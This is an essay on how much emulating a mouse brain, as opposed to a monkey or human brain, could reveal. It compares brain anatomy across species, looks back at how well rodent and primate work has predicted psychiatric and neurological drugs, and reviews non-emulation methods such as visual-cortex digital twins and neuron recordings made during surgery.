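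In the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's *Silence for thought* (2022), Helmstaedter compares the network to "a room full of museum guards, all mutually silencing each other" and suggests that it may lengthen working memory. That idea comes from theoretical models, not from the tissue. Emulating a small piece of human cortex, rather than a whole human brain, might be enough to test whether activity lasts longer with the network than without it. The tenfold estimate is based on only two people.

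*Of mice and men* (2025) examined the shape of neurons by modeling layers 2 and 3 of mouse and human cortex as cylinders of the same radius. The human layers are over four times as thick, at 1,070 micrometers compared with 235, yet the human cylinder holds fewer neurons, about 15,100 compared with 17,100. Although the human neurons are spread much more thinly, the pyramidal cells still formed strongly connected groups in the model. This result depends on counting a possible connection wherever an axon comes within 2 micrometers of a dendrite, and data from the recorded and mapped mouse cortex have already shown that closeness alone is a poor guide to real wiring.

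Dendrites also vary within a single brain. Elston, Benavides-Piccione and colleagues describe marked differences between cortical areas, with especially complex pyramidal cells in the granular prefrontal cortex of monkeys and apes. A model made by enlarging mouse visual neurons would lack these differences.

Primate neurons don't always have more connections than mouse neurons, either. Researchers compared 107 macaque and 81 mouse neurons from the visual cortex and found nearly 6,000 synapses in the macaque samples and over 9,700 in the mouse samples, according to UChicago Medicine's *Contrary to expectations, study finds primate neurons have fewer synapses than mice*.

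### The hypothalamus may differ more than expected

Cell atlases only partly support using mice to study the human hypothalamus, even though its survival circuits are so old that it should be one of the safest parts of the brain to study this way. In *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025) assembled 433,369 cells from 11 donors and compared the neurons with those in a mouse atlas. They describe the similarity as generally high, but 131 of the 413 groups of human neurons had no match in the mouse. Some mismatches arose because the two atlases cover slightly different areas. However, 30 of 91 human groups also had no match in the middle of the hypothalamus, which both atlases sampled well.

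Some parts of the hypothalamus are more alike in mice and people than others. *A spatial and projection-based transcriptomic atlas of paraventricular hypothalamic cell types* found a close match between the two species in a region that releases several hormones. The neurons that help control appetite differ more. One human group carries both the receptor for leptin, a hormone that signals how much fat the body has stored, and the receptor that the weight-loss drug semaglutide targets. Tadross and colleagues note that in mice, separate groups of these neurons carry the two receptors. Semaglutide makes both species lose weight, so a mouse emulation could reproduce the drug's effect but mislead researchers about which cells produce it in people.

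In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), Fei Chen and Evan Macosko offer an explanation for why the hypothalamus has so many cell types. They used atlases of the whole mouse brain to plot the number of neurons in each region against the number of cell types. In the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus, regions with far more neurons have only a few more types. In the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum (a group of structures deep in the forebrain), the number of types rises faster than the number of neurons.

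Chen and Macosko argue that the first group of regions learns and the second supplies innate drives, a division they take from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Tissue that learns is general-purpose, so evolution can expand it by making more copies. But swallowing needs its own circuit to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing, and that circuit would be no use for regulating thirst.

If this is right, the human cortex is largely a scaled-up version of a mouse's, while the regions that people think of as primitive keep acquiring new kinds of cell. A mouse emulation would then be more useful than expected for studying how the cortex learns, and less useful for studying human drives. But the plot compares regions within the mouse brain, so applying the rule across species is an extrapolation. The layer 4 cells found only in primates also suggest that the cortex changed in more than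 size as it evolved.

The unmatched third of the hypothalamus also isn't confirmation, because it can't fairly be compared with Hodge and colleagues' finding that no major class of cell was missing in the cortex. Tadross and colleagues counted matches at the finest level of sorting, where the cortex also had few exact pairs.

### What a monkey would add, and what only a person would

Lear and colleagues provide the motor cortex figures below and the rat and human shares of neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex. The macaque share comes from *Sex Differences in Brain Transcriptomes of Juvenile Cynomolgus Macaques*.

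| Feature | Mouse | Macaque | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex as a share of the brain | 28% (rat) | 72% | 80% |
| Granular prefrontal cortex | none, on the usual account | present | present; most of the frontal lobe |
| Size of the interneuron pool in cortex, relative to the mouse | 1 | about 2.5 | about 2.5 |
| HTR3A serotonin receptor in cortex | present | absent (marmoset) | absent |
| Motor areas in cortex | 2 (rodents) | at least 8 | at least 8 |
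| Direct fibers from cortex to the neurons that drive muscles | no | yes | yes |
| Way of reporting what it perceives | trained response | trained response | words |
| Language | no | no | yes |

Most of the anatomical differences between mouse and human brains are already present in the macaque. If emulation stopped at monkeys instead of mice, it would include the granular prefrontal cortex, the larger pool of interneurons, the primate motor system and probably most of the serotonin pattern. Emulating a human brain would add many more neurons and the abilities that no monkey has.

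Language is the clearest difference. Mice call to one another in ultrasound and monkeys have alarm calls, but neither forms sentences. Neither can reason explicitly about morality, either. Rats sometimes avoid an action that shocks another rat, and an emulated rodent might show where that reluctance comes from, but it couldn't show how a person weighs the reluctance against a promise or decides that a rule she grew up with is unjust.

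The difference in planning is more a matter of degree. A mouse can choose a route through a maze, and a monkey can keep a goal in mind through several steps. A monkey emulation should therefore reveal more than a mouse emulation about how the granular prefrontal cortex helps with planning. But no monkey comes close to planning as far ahead as a person, who can spend ten years training for a job she has only read about.

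### An emulation that can say what it experiences

Scientists who study consciousness usually have to ask people what they experienced, but they can't record most of a person's neurons. Mouse neurons are easier to record, but a mouse can answer only with a trained response, such as licking a spout. Scientists could ask an emulated person what they experienced and also see every neuron involved in the answer.

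Suppose a word flashes on a screen so briefly that people notice it about half the time. Researchers could compare a run in which the emulated person says she saw the word with one in which she says she didn't, and trace the difference back to where it began. They could also restore her saved state, weaken one set of connections and see whether her answer changes. Rerunning the moment without asking her anything would help separate the activity involved in seeing from the activity involved in preparing to answer, which has long been difficult in human experiments. The distinction matters because some theories, including global workspace theory, give the frontal cortex a central part in conscious experience, while others locate experience mainly at the back of the brain.

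A monkey emulation could do some of this. Lear and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated the visual cortex of macaques in the shape of letters, and the monkeys reported the letters with eye movements. But a monkey can only answer the question it has learned to answer, while a person can mention something nobody thought to ask about. Chen and Macosko cite patients who felt despair, shame or déjà vu when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus, and it's hard to see how anyone would train a monkey to report déjà vu.

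These experiments wouldn't prove that the emulation is conscious. A faithful emulation would give the same answers as the original person whether or not it experienced anything. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, generally hold that an ordinary computer running a perfect emulation would have little or no consciousness. They could accept that all its answers correctly predict what the person would say and still deny that it experiences anything.

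The experiments could explain, down to the level of individual neurons, why people say they are conscious. That would be a huge advance, and it would probably refute some theories about which parts of the brain are responsible. But the more an emulation's reports count as evidence of real experience, the more the emulation resembles Bradley and Saad's Emma, and a mouse cap is supposed to prevent treatment like hers.

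### What anatomy can and can't prove about function

Defenders of the mouse have good evidence that its brain has much in common with primate and human brains. They share circuits as well as classes of cell. Wong, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing mouse and human brains*, discuss recordings of the synapses between excitatory neurons and two classes of inhibitory neuron. These synapses behave differently depending on which class receives the signal, and the difference is much the same in mice and people. Wildenberg, Li and colleagues, in *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice*, expected synapses to form more slowly in macaques than in mice, but found that they form at similar rates and at similar times after birth.

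This is a strong argument that a mouse emulation would teach us a lot about how a small patch of human cortex works, but a weak argument that it would teach us what a whole human cortex does. Chen and Macosko themselves stress that very similar tissue can handle faces, music or mathematics, depending on its inputs and what it has learned. They also point out that the cortex in the human lineage grew to twice the size of a chimpanzee's in about six million years, largely by adding more of the same tissue. If the most distinctive human abilities depend on having that much cortex and a human upbringing, studying one patch carefully won't reveal them.

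Anatomical differences can be just as misleading. Primates have a larger pool of interneurons than mice, but their pyramidal cells do not receive more inhibition. Anatomy is most decisive when a part is missing altogether. Mice have no direct fibers from the cortex to the neurons that drive muscles, so a mouse emulation could not show how those fibers recover from a stroke.

The direct fibers that mice lack may contribute less to primates' unusual finger skill than people assume. Stuart Baker's laboratory found that an older pathway from the brainstem, which other mammals share, also helps control the hand. Its cells changed their firing during a monkey's precise finger movements as much as the cells of the newer, direct pathway did. When researchers damaged the direct pathway in macaques, the older one strengthened its connections to the muscles that close the hand but not to those that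 open it. Lear and colleagues think this explains why many stroke patients can grip an object well but struggle to let it go.

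## How well mouse findings have predicted psychiatric and neurological treatments

Tissue comparisons show where mouse and human brains differ, but the results of giving people drugs that had worked in rodents are a better guide to how much those differences matter to patients. Researchers call a model's ability to predict results in patients its predictive validity. Since an emulated mouse would share a real one's failings, the record of real mice also gives a fair idea of what mouse emulation could do for medicine.

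### How often new treatments succeed

A new drug usually goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly checks safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on large groups. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) analyzed 10,954 drug programs from 2014 to 2023, counting a drug separately for each disease. A psychiatric drug entering Phase I had an 8.8 percent chance of approval and a neurological drug 5.3 percent, compared with 6.7 percent across all diseases. Psychiatric drugs therefore did better than average, despite their reputation for failure, and cancer drugs did worse than either group, at 4.7 percent. But brain drugs tend to fail late, when failure costs most. According to *PET in neurotherapeutic discovery and development*, companies abandon nearly half of the brain drugs that reach Phase III because the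 drugs don't work.

These rates cover only drugs that had already done well enough in animals to reach human trials. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) started from the animal studies instead and tracked 367 therapies. Among those whose first animal study was at least ten years old, 50 percent reached a human study, 40 percent reached a randomized trial and 5 percent won approval. Only 16 of them were for mental disorders. Eight reached a human study, five reached a randomized trial and none won approval, but 16 is too few to say much about psychiatry as a whole.

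Ineichen and colleagues also report 86 percent agreement between positive results in animals and in people. The figure compares how often animal studies and clinical studies, including small early ones, came out positive. It doesn't measure the chance that a drug that works in mice will work in patients. For 49 of the therapies, the first animal experiment came after the first human trial, so it couldn't have predicted that trial's result.

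Scientists disagree about how often misleading animal results cause drugs to fail in clinical trials. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, found that between 80 and 91 percent of drugs entering trials have failed in every period since the 1960s. They attribute 77 percent of the failures to biological causes, such as a drug being unsafe or ineffective. Several of them work for groups that oppose animal testing. Groenen objected that persistent failure doesn't prove that animal models are the root cause. Filipova's team replied in *Six decades of evidence* that Groenen hadn't shown animal results to be broadly reliable either. A drug may fail because the mouse results were misleading, or because its developers chose the wrong dose or the wrong patients, and the 77 percent includes both kinds of failure.

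### Errors about mice and errors about people

Mouse experiments can produce two kinds of error. Measurement error is a wrong result about mice, caused by too few animals, poor design or an inability to observe most of the brain. Species error occurs when a result is true of mice but not of people. A mouse emulation could remove much of the measurement error, but even a perfect one would leave all of the species error.

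Animal experiments have plenty of measurement error to remove. Spanagel (2022), in *Ten Points to Improve Reproducibility and Translation of Animal Research*, notes that exploratory experiments typically use between 5 and 12 animals. He cites a review of 271 published animal studies, of which 89 percent did not assign animals to groups at random and 83 percent did not report whether the people taking measurements knew which animals had received the treatment. In another study, three laboratories tested the same eight inbred strains of mice and matched everything they could, including the lighting and the brand of food, but still got strikingly different results on something as simple as how much a mouse runs around.

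Emulation would solve most of these problems. Researchers could give a drug to one copy of an emulated mouse and not to another, so they wouldn't need random assignment to make the groups comparable. Two laboratories that ran the same file in the same virtual cage should get the same result.

Other problems would remain with emulated mice. More than 90 percent of published studies in neuroscience report positive results, and a laboratory that doesn't publish its negative results from real mice could also withhold those from emulated ones. Spanagel also points out that researchers usually inject mice with drugs that patients will swallow. An emulated brain has no gut or liver, so researchers would have to estimate how much of a swallowed drug reaches it. Many psychiatric patients also improve on a placebo, which makes it harder for a real drug to stand out, whereas neither a real mouse nor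 an emulated one would know that anyone was trying to treat it.

### Fragile X, the best case for a mouse model

Fragile X syndrome, the leading single-gene cause of intellectual disability and autism, should have been one of the easiest brain disorders to study in mice. In people who have it, the gene FMR1 is switched off, so cells stop making the protein it codes for. Researchers can delete the same gene in a mouse.

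Mark Bear and colleagues proposed that without this protein, a glutamate receptor called mGluR5 affects synapses too strongly. A drug that damps the receptor should then compensate, and in mice it did. *From Discovery to Innovative Translational Approaches in 80 Years of Fragile X* reports that treatment improved anxiety, repetitive behavior, seizures and the abnormal shape of the tiny spines where neurons receive signals. A drug of this kind also helped fruit flies with a version of the disorder. The mouse results led to a surge of human research, and *Fragile X targeted pharmacotherapy* counts 22 clinical studies from 2008 onward, most of which targeted mGluR5 or tried to strengthen inhibition.

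The early human results also looked good. *Molecular Biomarkers in Fragile X Syndrome* describes a study of 30 people in which Novartis's drug mavoglurant seemed to help seven men whose FMR1 gene was completely silent. Larger 12-week trials later failed to find the same benefit, even in patients whose gene was completely silent. Novartis stopped its trials in 2014, according to *White matter as a monitoring biomarker for neurodevelopmental disorder intervention studies*.

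Longer experiments in mice could have predicted this failure, so it shouldn't be put down simply to the difference between species. Many of the successful mouse experiments tested the drugs' immediate effects, while patients took theirs for months. *mGluR5 Negative Modulators for Fragile X* (Stoppel, McCamphill and colleagues, 2021) reports that fragile X mice given a similar drug repeatedly became resistant to it, and that it lost its effect on their seizures and their overexcitable sensory cortex. Bear, the person most associated with the theory, was one of the researchers.

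Tolerance may not be the whole explanation. Most of the trials enrolled adults and adolescents, because regulators want new drugs tested in adults first, and by that age it may be too late to change much in a developmental disorder. The trials may also have measured the wrong thing. *Effects of mavoglurant on visual attention and pupil reactivity while viewing photographs* reports that the drug improved how patients looked at faces in the laboratory, although their everyday behavior improved no more than on placebo.

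A mouse emulation could have revealed the tolerance before anyone ran a trial, but only if its receptors and synapses adapted to the drug over weeks, as real ones do. In an emulation with fixed receptors, the drug would have kept working indefinitely, and repeating the experiment would have made researchers more confident in the wrong result.

### Schizophrenia and the argument over disease models

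For decades, every approved drug for schizophrenia worked mainly by blocking a dopamine receptor called D2. Research in rats suggested another approach. Anthony Grace's laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh injects pregnant rats with MAM, a chemical that disrupts the development of the fetal brain. Most of the offspring's abnormalities appear in late adolescence, about when schizophrenia appears in people. Their hippocampus becomes overactive and drives up the activity of their dopamine neurons, and studies of patients have found signs of both. A drug that reduced the hippocampal overactivity or its effects might therefore treat schizophrenia without blocking D2.

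*Using animal models for the studies of schizophrenia and depression* (Uliana, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes three drugs that looked promising in animals and early trials but failed in large trials: Lilly's glutamate drug pomaglumetad; a Roche drug that boosts a glutamate receptor by raising glycine levels; and a Pfizer drug that blocks the enzyme PDE10.

Uliana and colleagues, including Grace, blame the trials. Most of the patients had taken D2 blockers for years, and the companies took them off those drugs only a week or two before starting the new one. A brain deprived of dopamine signals grows more D2 receptors to compensate. Once the old drug is gone, the extra receptors make the brain oversensitive to dopamine, and a drug that acts on the hippocampus can't fix that. The Pittsburgh group tested this by giving MAM rats the D2 blocker haloperidol for three weeks and then withdrawing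 it for one. A new drug that had worked very well in untreated MAM rats had no effect in these rats. Later analyses of the pomaglumetad trials found that the drug had helped some patients, particularly those at an earlier stage of the illness.

This clever defense may well explain some of the failures. But its evidence that rats weren't at fault comes from rats, and the benefit in patients early in their illness was found by searching failed trials for a group that did well, which is also why the seven men with fragile X looked so promising. Uliana and colleagues also claim more than their defense requires when they argue that only another D2 blocker can work after a D2 blocker. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved xanomeline-trospium, which doesn't block D2 and had beaten placebo in patients who came off their earlier antipsychotics shortly before the trial.

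Hyman questions a more basic assumption, that a rodent can have a human mental illness at all. A genetic study of nearly 37,000 people with schizophrenia found 108 places in the genome linked to the illness, and an average risk variant raised a person's chance of developing it from 1 percent to 1.08 percent. People become ill because they carry many such variants, in different combinations, along with bad luck and a difficult environment. Putting one variant into a mouse should have no noticeable effect. Putting in hundreds wouldn't help much either, because most of them lie in the DNA that controls gene activity, which differs greatly between mice and people.

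Even a severe mutation can be hard to interpret. In one experiment that Hyman describes, researchers bred the same damaging mutation into several strains of mice. Its effects varied with the strain, and sometimes vanished or reversed. An emulation of one inbred mouse would give an exact answer that might be wrong for a mouse of another strain.

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Uliana and colleagues accept that nobody can reproduce the genetics of schizophrenia in a rat. Instead, they try to reproduce the damaged circuit and judge a model by how many separate findings in patients it matches. The main dispute is whether disturbing a rat's circuit with a chemical makes it go wrong in the same way as a patient's. Hyman warns against trusting resemblance, since insects and birds both have wings but evolved them separately. He still wants scientists to use mice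 for basic research, as long as they don't call the result a model of a disease.

Hyman's position implies that a mouse emulation would be quite useful as a scientific instrument but a very poor way to choose psychiatric drugs. If Uliana and colleagues are right, the failures happened partly because nobody thought to run certain experiments. An emulation would then be more useful, because those experiments would be easy to run on it. For example, researchers could give an emulated rodent a D2 blocker for months, withdraw it and watch every receptor respond, then design a fairer trial.

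### Antidepressants and the swimming test

In the forced swim test, a researcher puts a mouse or rat in a cylinder of water it can't climb out of. After a while the animal stops struggling and floats. Antidepressants make it struggle longer, so for decades scientists treated floating as a sign of despair and used the test to look for new antidepressants.

According to Hyman, tests such as the forced swim test have produced no approved psychiatric drugs except ones that work in the same way as the drugs used to develop the tests, which doctors had first discovered in patients. Uliana and colleagues defend animal models in general, but they also doubt the forced swim test, because floating may reflect how an animal copes with stress rather than how miserable it is. If so, measuring the floating more accurately would not help. An emulated mouse would float in virtual water, and an antidepressant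 would make it struggle. Researchers could see exactly which circuits made it stop struggling, and they might learn that those circuits have little to do with mood, but they would still need a better test.

Ketamine is a partial exception. In 1990 Ramon Trullas and Phil Skolnick reported that drugs that block NMDA receptors, ketamine's main target, made mice struggle longer in the swimming test. Ten years later a very small trial at Yale found that ketamine relieved depression within hours or days, much faster than ordinary antidepressants. The mouse result was a real hint, but doctors could follow it up quickly only because ketamine was already a common anesthetic. The FDA approved a form of ketamine for depression in 2019, the year after Hyman's article appeared.

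Rodents have since been more useful for working out what ketamine does. Uliana and colleagues describe experiments on rats that had learned to be helpless. Ketamine quickly restored the activity of their dopamine neurons and reversed the weakening of connections from the hippocampus to a reward area. It did neither in ordinary rats. An emulation of a healthy mouse could therefore miss what a drug does in an unhealthy one, and its makers would first have to find an acceptable way to make it unhealthy.

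### Where rodents pointed the right way

Insomnia drugs that block orexin are probably the best recent example of animal research leading to a new kind of brain drug. Two teams discovered orexin, a signaling molecule made by a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, in 1998. The next year Masashi Yanagisawa's group deleted its gene in mice, and the mice collapsed abruptly while active, much like people with narcolepsy. At about the same time Emmanuel Mignot's group traced an inherited narcolepsy in dogs to a faulty orexin receptor. Other researchers soon found that most people with the classic form of narcolepsy have lost their orexin. This suggested that blocking orexin might help people with insomnia fall asleep. The FDA approved the first such drug, suvorexant, in 2014, and has approved two more since.

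Mouse findings about orexin were easier to apply to people than those about schizophrenia, for several reasons. Sleep is an old survival function that mammals share, and scientists can measure it with electrodes in mice, dogs and people and get nearly equivalent results. Orexin was also missing in a human disease, so they could check the mouse findings against patients within about a year. A mouse emulation would be most useful for problems like this one. It could reveal what its parts do together, but an emulation built in 1997 would have left out orexin because nobody knew it existed.

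Xanomeline-trospium, which IQVIA's *Mind over matter* (2025) calls the first new approach to treating schizophrenia in over 30 years, came from an observation in patients rather than in rodents. When Lilly tested xanomeline for Alzheimer's disease in the 1990s, doctors noticed that patients taking it had fewer hallucinations and delusions. Rodent experiments then supported the idea that it could treat psychosis and helped identify which receptors were responsible. Side effects, especially nausea and vomiting, held xanomeline back until another company combined it with trospium, which blocks the same family of receptors in the rest of the body but hardly enters the brain.

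### Treatments that leaned on monkeys

Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease owes a lot to experiments on monkeys. In the early 1980s, several drug users in California injected a badly made synthetic opioid and within days could barely move. The contaminant responsible, MPTP, kills the same dopamine neurons that die in Parkinson's disease. It affects monkeys similarly, but rats largely resist it. In 1990, Hagai Bergman, Thomas Wichmann and Mahlon DeLong showed that destroying the subthalamic nucleus, a small brain structure, relieved symptoms in monkeys given MPTP. In Grenoble, Alim-Louis Benabid's group was already treating patients' tremor by sending rapid electrical pulses into another part of the brain. A few years after the 1990 result, researchers showed that stimulating the subthalamic nucleus also helped monkeys, and Benabid's group began doing it in patients.

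Lear and colleagues describe a newer treatment that came from the work on the old brainstem pathway to the hand. Stuart Baker's laboratory was testing whether magnetic stimulation of a monkey's cortex would reach this pathway. It did, but the neurons also responded strongly to the machine's loud click. The laboratory then built a wearable device that pairs clicks with small electric shocks to a muscle, and in a clinical trial it produced a lasting improvement in stroke patients' hands. Researchers developed a treatment for one form of blindness first in mice and then in monkeys, using gene therapy to make cells in the retina respond to light. One blind patient can now detect some objects with the help of special goggles.

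Dwulit, Morey and van der Staay (2025), in *Incorporating farm animal models for the study of neuropsychiatric diseases*, give monkeys the highest predictive validity of any animal for human brain disorders. They base this on how closely monkeys are related to people rather than on how many treatments carried over. The successes above mostly concern movement and vision, where primates have distinctive anatomy and a researcher can see whether the treatment worked. One failure was the stroke drug NXY-059, which protected the brains of both rats and marmosets but did not work in a large human trial.

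A mouse cap would not have prevented any of the monkey work, because the cap doesn't cover living monkeys. It would forbid emulated monkeys that could replace them. An emulated macaque might have revealed the role of the subthalamic nucleus without anyone poisoning a real one, so people who care about suffering have reasons both to want the cap and to regret it. The click would have been harder to find in an emulation, since nobody was looking for it and it happened because a physical machine made a noise.

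### More tests or better tests

A mouse emulation would let researchers test enormous numbers of drugs, but the history of drug research suggests that this would be less useful than it sounds. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, try to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemistry, genetics and automated testing improved enormously.

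Their explanation is that good drugs are rare among candidates, which makes a test's accuracy far more important than its speed. In their calculations, raising the correlation between a test's results and the results in patients by 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. They also suspect that the average test has become less accurate over time, because diseases with good animal models soon get good drugs and researchers move on to diseases with poor models.

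An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to emulation. Suppose that 5 percent of candidate drugs would work in people, and that a test passes 70 percent of the drugs that work and rejects 70 percent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 would work, and 35 of these would pass. But 285 of the 950 drugs that don't work would also pass, so only 35 of the 320 drugs that pass, or 11 percent, would work. The table repeats the calculation for better tests, whose accuracies are also invented.

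| Assumed accuracy of the test | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Share of passes that work | Passes per working drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35 | 285 | 11% | 9.1 |
| 75% | 37.5 | 237.5 | 14% | 7.3 |
| 90% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 3.1 |

The 70 percent row could represent today's mouse experiments, the 75 percent row a mouse emulation that removes some measurement error, and the 90 percent row a very good human emulation. If so, the mouse emulation would help companies avoid about one in five failed trials, saving them billions of dollars, and the human emulation would help them avoid about two in three.

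Nobody knows whether those are the right rows. Companies seldom give people a drug that failed in mice, so there is hardly any evidence on how many of those drugs would have worked in people. The 11 percent in the top row is close to the 8.8 percent of psychiatric drugs that win approval, but many other assumptions would give a similar figure, and companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons.

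Suppose researchers run the 70 percent test twice and keep only the drugs that pass both times. If the mistakes are random measurement errors, the share of passing drugs that work doubles from 11 to 22 percent, although about half of the good drugs are lost. If the mistakes are species errors, every repeat gives the same results and the share stays at 11 percent. A mouse emulation would therefore be very useful if most mistakes are measurement errors, but of little use if most come from differences between mice and humans.

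These cases don't settle whether measurement error or species error matters more. Fragile X and perhaps pomaglumetad suggest that better rodent experiments would have prevented some expensive failures. The swimming test and the genetics of schizophrenia suggest that even the best mouse experiments would not be enough for much of psychiatry. Measurement error probably matters more for seizures, sleep and movement, and species error more for schizophrenia and depression. If so, stopping at the mouse would do most of its medical damage in psychiatry.

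### Whether an emulated patient would predict better

All this assumes that a human emulation would predict drug effects well. It would remove the error that comes from using a mouse brain in place of a human one. A scan of the brain of someone with schizophrenia would also avoid Hyman's problem, which no mouse could, because the wiring would already reflect the effects of hundreds of gene variants, without anyone needing to know which ones. This is the strongest medical argument for emulating people.

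Drugs bind to receptors, change the levels of neuromodulators, and over days or weeks cause synapses and whole cells to adapt. The large brain models built so far mostly leave these things out. Uliana and colleagues give an example of why they matter. In normal rats, antipsychotics first make more dopamine neurons active, and it takes three or four weeks of treatment for the drugs to shut many of them down. In MAM rats, whose dopamine neurons are already overactive, the shutdown is rapid, which better fits the fact that some patients improve within days. To forecast the effect of an antipsychotic, an emulation would need the right receptors in the right cells, the slow adaptation and the illness itself. A human emulation without them could easily be a worse guide than a live mouse, which has all its receptors and adapts without being programmed. Models of individual epilepsy patients can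 leave out more of this detail, because a seizure is over in minutes.

A laboratory would need a large and varied group of emulated patients, because patients differ in their genes, their symptoms and the drugs they have already taken. Each would have to stay ill for weeks of simulated time, and the laboratory would also need untreated copies for comparison. Testing treatments this way comes closer than any other medical use of emulation to what the cap is meant to prevent.

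Some of a drug's dangers have causes outside the brain. Ineichen and colleagues mention natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug that worked in animals and in people. The animal studies didn't reveal a severe side effect because it comes from a virus that rodents don't carry. An emulated human brain wouldn't have revealed it either, unless its makers had thought to include the virus and an immune system.

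Human trials are an unreliable standard for judging these predictions. RAPS's *Study finds variation in evidence for FDA approval* reports that the antidepressant gepirone had two positive trials and ten negative ones, and that the FDA turned it down three times before approving it. Even a perfect emulation would contradict some of these trials, because their results conflict.

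## What can be learned about primate and human brains without emulating them

Stopping brain emulation at the mouse would lose nothing wherever another permitted method gives the same answer. Scientists already study monkey and human brains without emulating them, and they have made more progress than one might expect on some questions, particularly about vision and speech.

### Pictures that control a monkey's neurons

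For vision, the best substitute for emulating a monkey is a digital twin. Most macaque twins model V4, a middle stage of the visual system whose neurons respond to curves, textures and colors. Some also model V1, the first stage in the cortex, where neurons mainly respond to edges.

Neuroscientists have put these twins to an unusually demanding test by using them to design images that should make a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible, then showing the images to the monkey. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used this method in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* to push sites in V4 beyond the firing rates they naturally reach. They also partly succeeded in driving one site while keeping its neighbors quiet.

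*Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* describes a similar test on single neurons. The researchers recorded more than 1,200 neurons in two monkeys as they viewed thousands of grayscale photographs for 120 milliseconds each. For each of 55 neurons in one monkey, they used a model to design the image that should excite it most, and showed the animal that image the same day. On average, the neurons responded more strongly to these images than to the best photographs the model could find among 5,000, even though the photographs looked much like the designed images. The model was less successful at predicting ordinary responses. Its average correlation with the recordings was 0.43 across all the neurons and 0.61 for the 55, which the researchers had picked partly because the model predicted them well.

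Researchers can control a neuron without understanding it, and a twin with millions of parameters can be almost as opaque as the brain. In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tried to explain what neurons respond to, using twins of 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons. For each neuron, they ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and kept the 15 that drove it most and the 15 that drove it least. A language model then described what each set had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the description. In V4, the new pictures pushed 96 percent of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10 percent for random photographs. But Lad and colleagues measured those responses in the twin, not in monkeys. If the twin mispredicts a neuron's responses, the description could also be wrong and still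 pass this test.

In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) built a V4 model with 60 million parameters by alternating between recording from macaques and retraining the model. They then compressed it into models with roughly 12,000 parameters, about 5,000 times fewer, and comparable accuracy. The compressed models are small enough to study in detail. Cowley and colleagues worked out how one of them detects dots, which gave them a hypothesis about the circuit that others can test in real V4 neurons.

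This seriously challenges the idea that scientists need to emulate a monkey's visual cortex to understand it. The method probably won't extend easily to planning, though, because researchers can show a monkey any picture but can't give it whatever intention they choose. Some twins are also too coarse to reveal single neurons. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) used a twin trained on recordings from three macaques. Each of its pixels covers a patch of cortex 90 micrometers across and combines the activity of the neurons within it.

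### Listening to human neurons during surgery

No monkey emulation could explain language, but scientists have begun to record individual neurons in people as they listen and speak. Zanichelli and colleagues describe studies that used Neuropixels, thin silicon probes with hundreds of recording sites, during brain surgery. In one, eight people listened to speech while the probes recorded 685 neurons in total in the temporal lobe. Individual neurons responded to particular consonants, vowels or changes in pitch, and neurons at different depths in the cortex responded to different features. In another, the activity of 272 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of five people reflected the structure of a word before the person said it. In a third, with only three people, some prefrontal neurons responded to words with particular meanings, and their activity also depended on the sentence.

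No mouse or monkey could have provided these results, and nobody had to emulate a human brain to get them. But the recordings usually last only 10 to 20 minutes and capture at most about 100 neurons at once. The brain also moves with every heartbeat and breath, which makes it hard to track the same cells. Researchers can record only where a patient's surgery gives them access.

Implants last much longer. Paralyzed volunteers have lived for years with grids of 96 electrodes, though the grids often record well under 150 separate neurons. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and transmits wirelessly, so people can use it at home. By 2025, its first three users had spent more than 4,900 hours controlling computers with it.

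Working out cause and effect is the bigger problem. Switching chosen neurons on and off with light, as researchers do in mice, would require putting new genes into people's neurons and getting light deep into the brain. Magnetic pulses and implanted stimulators affect large groups of cells at once. So when a prefrontal neuron fires just before someone says "dog", researchers can't switch off that one cell to test whether it helped choose the word. Functional MRI covers the whole brain without surgery, but it measures blood oxygen rather than firing, and even a fine scan combines the signals from tens of thousands of neurons in each cubic millimeter.

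### Human tissue, living and preserved

Researchers have much more control over brain tissue that surgeons have removed than over a living patient's brain. They can keep a slice of the tissue alive, attach a fine glass electrode to one neuron and inject current to see how the neuron responds. They can also block a particular ion channel with a drug, or stimulate one neuron and record from another to measure the connection between them. This is the best way to find out whether a rule learned in mice holds for human cells. But the slice is no longer part of a working brain, so researchers can see what a drug does to a synapse but not how that change affects a person's perception or thinking.

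Preserved tissue shows the wiring in far more detail. The mapped cubic millimeter of human temporal cortex came from an epilepsy operation. Software found about 150 million synapses in it, and the data fill 1.4 petabytes but include no recording of the neurons' activity. Experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct the software's errors in each neuron they checked. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, so a complete map depends on software that needs almost no correction.

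Scientists could learn a lot from small samples in the meantime. Zanichelli and colleagues say we know surprisingly little about basic facts such as how many synapses human neurons have in different brain areas, and they suggest mapping tiny pieces from many parts of several people's brains.

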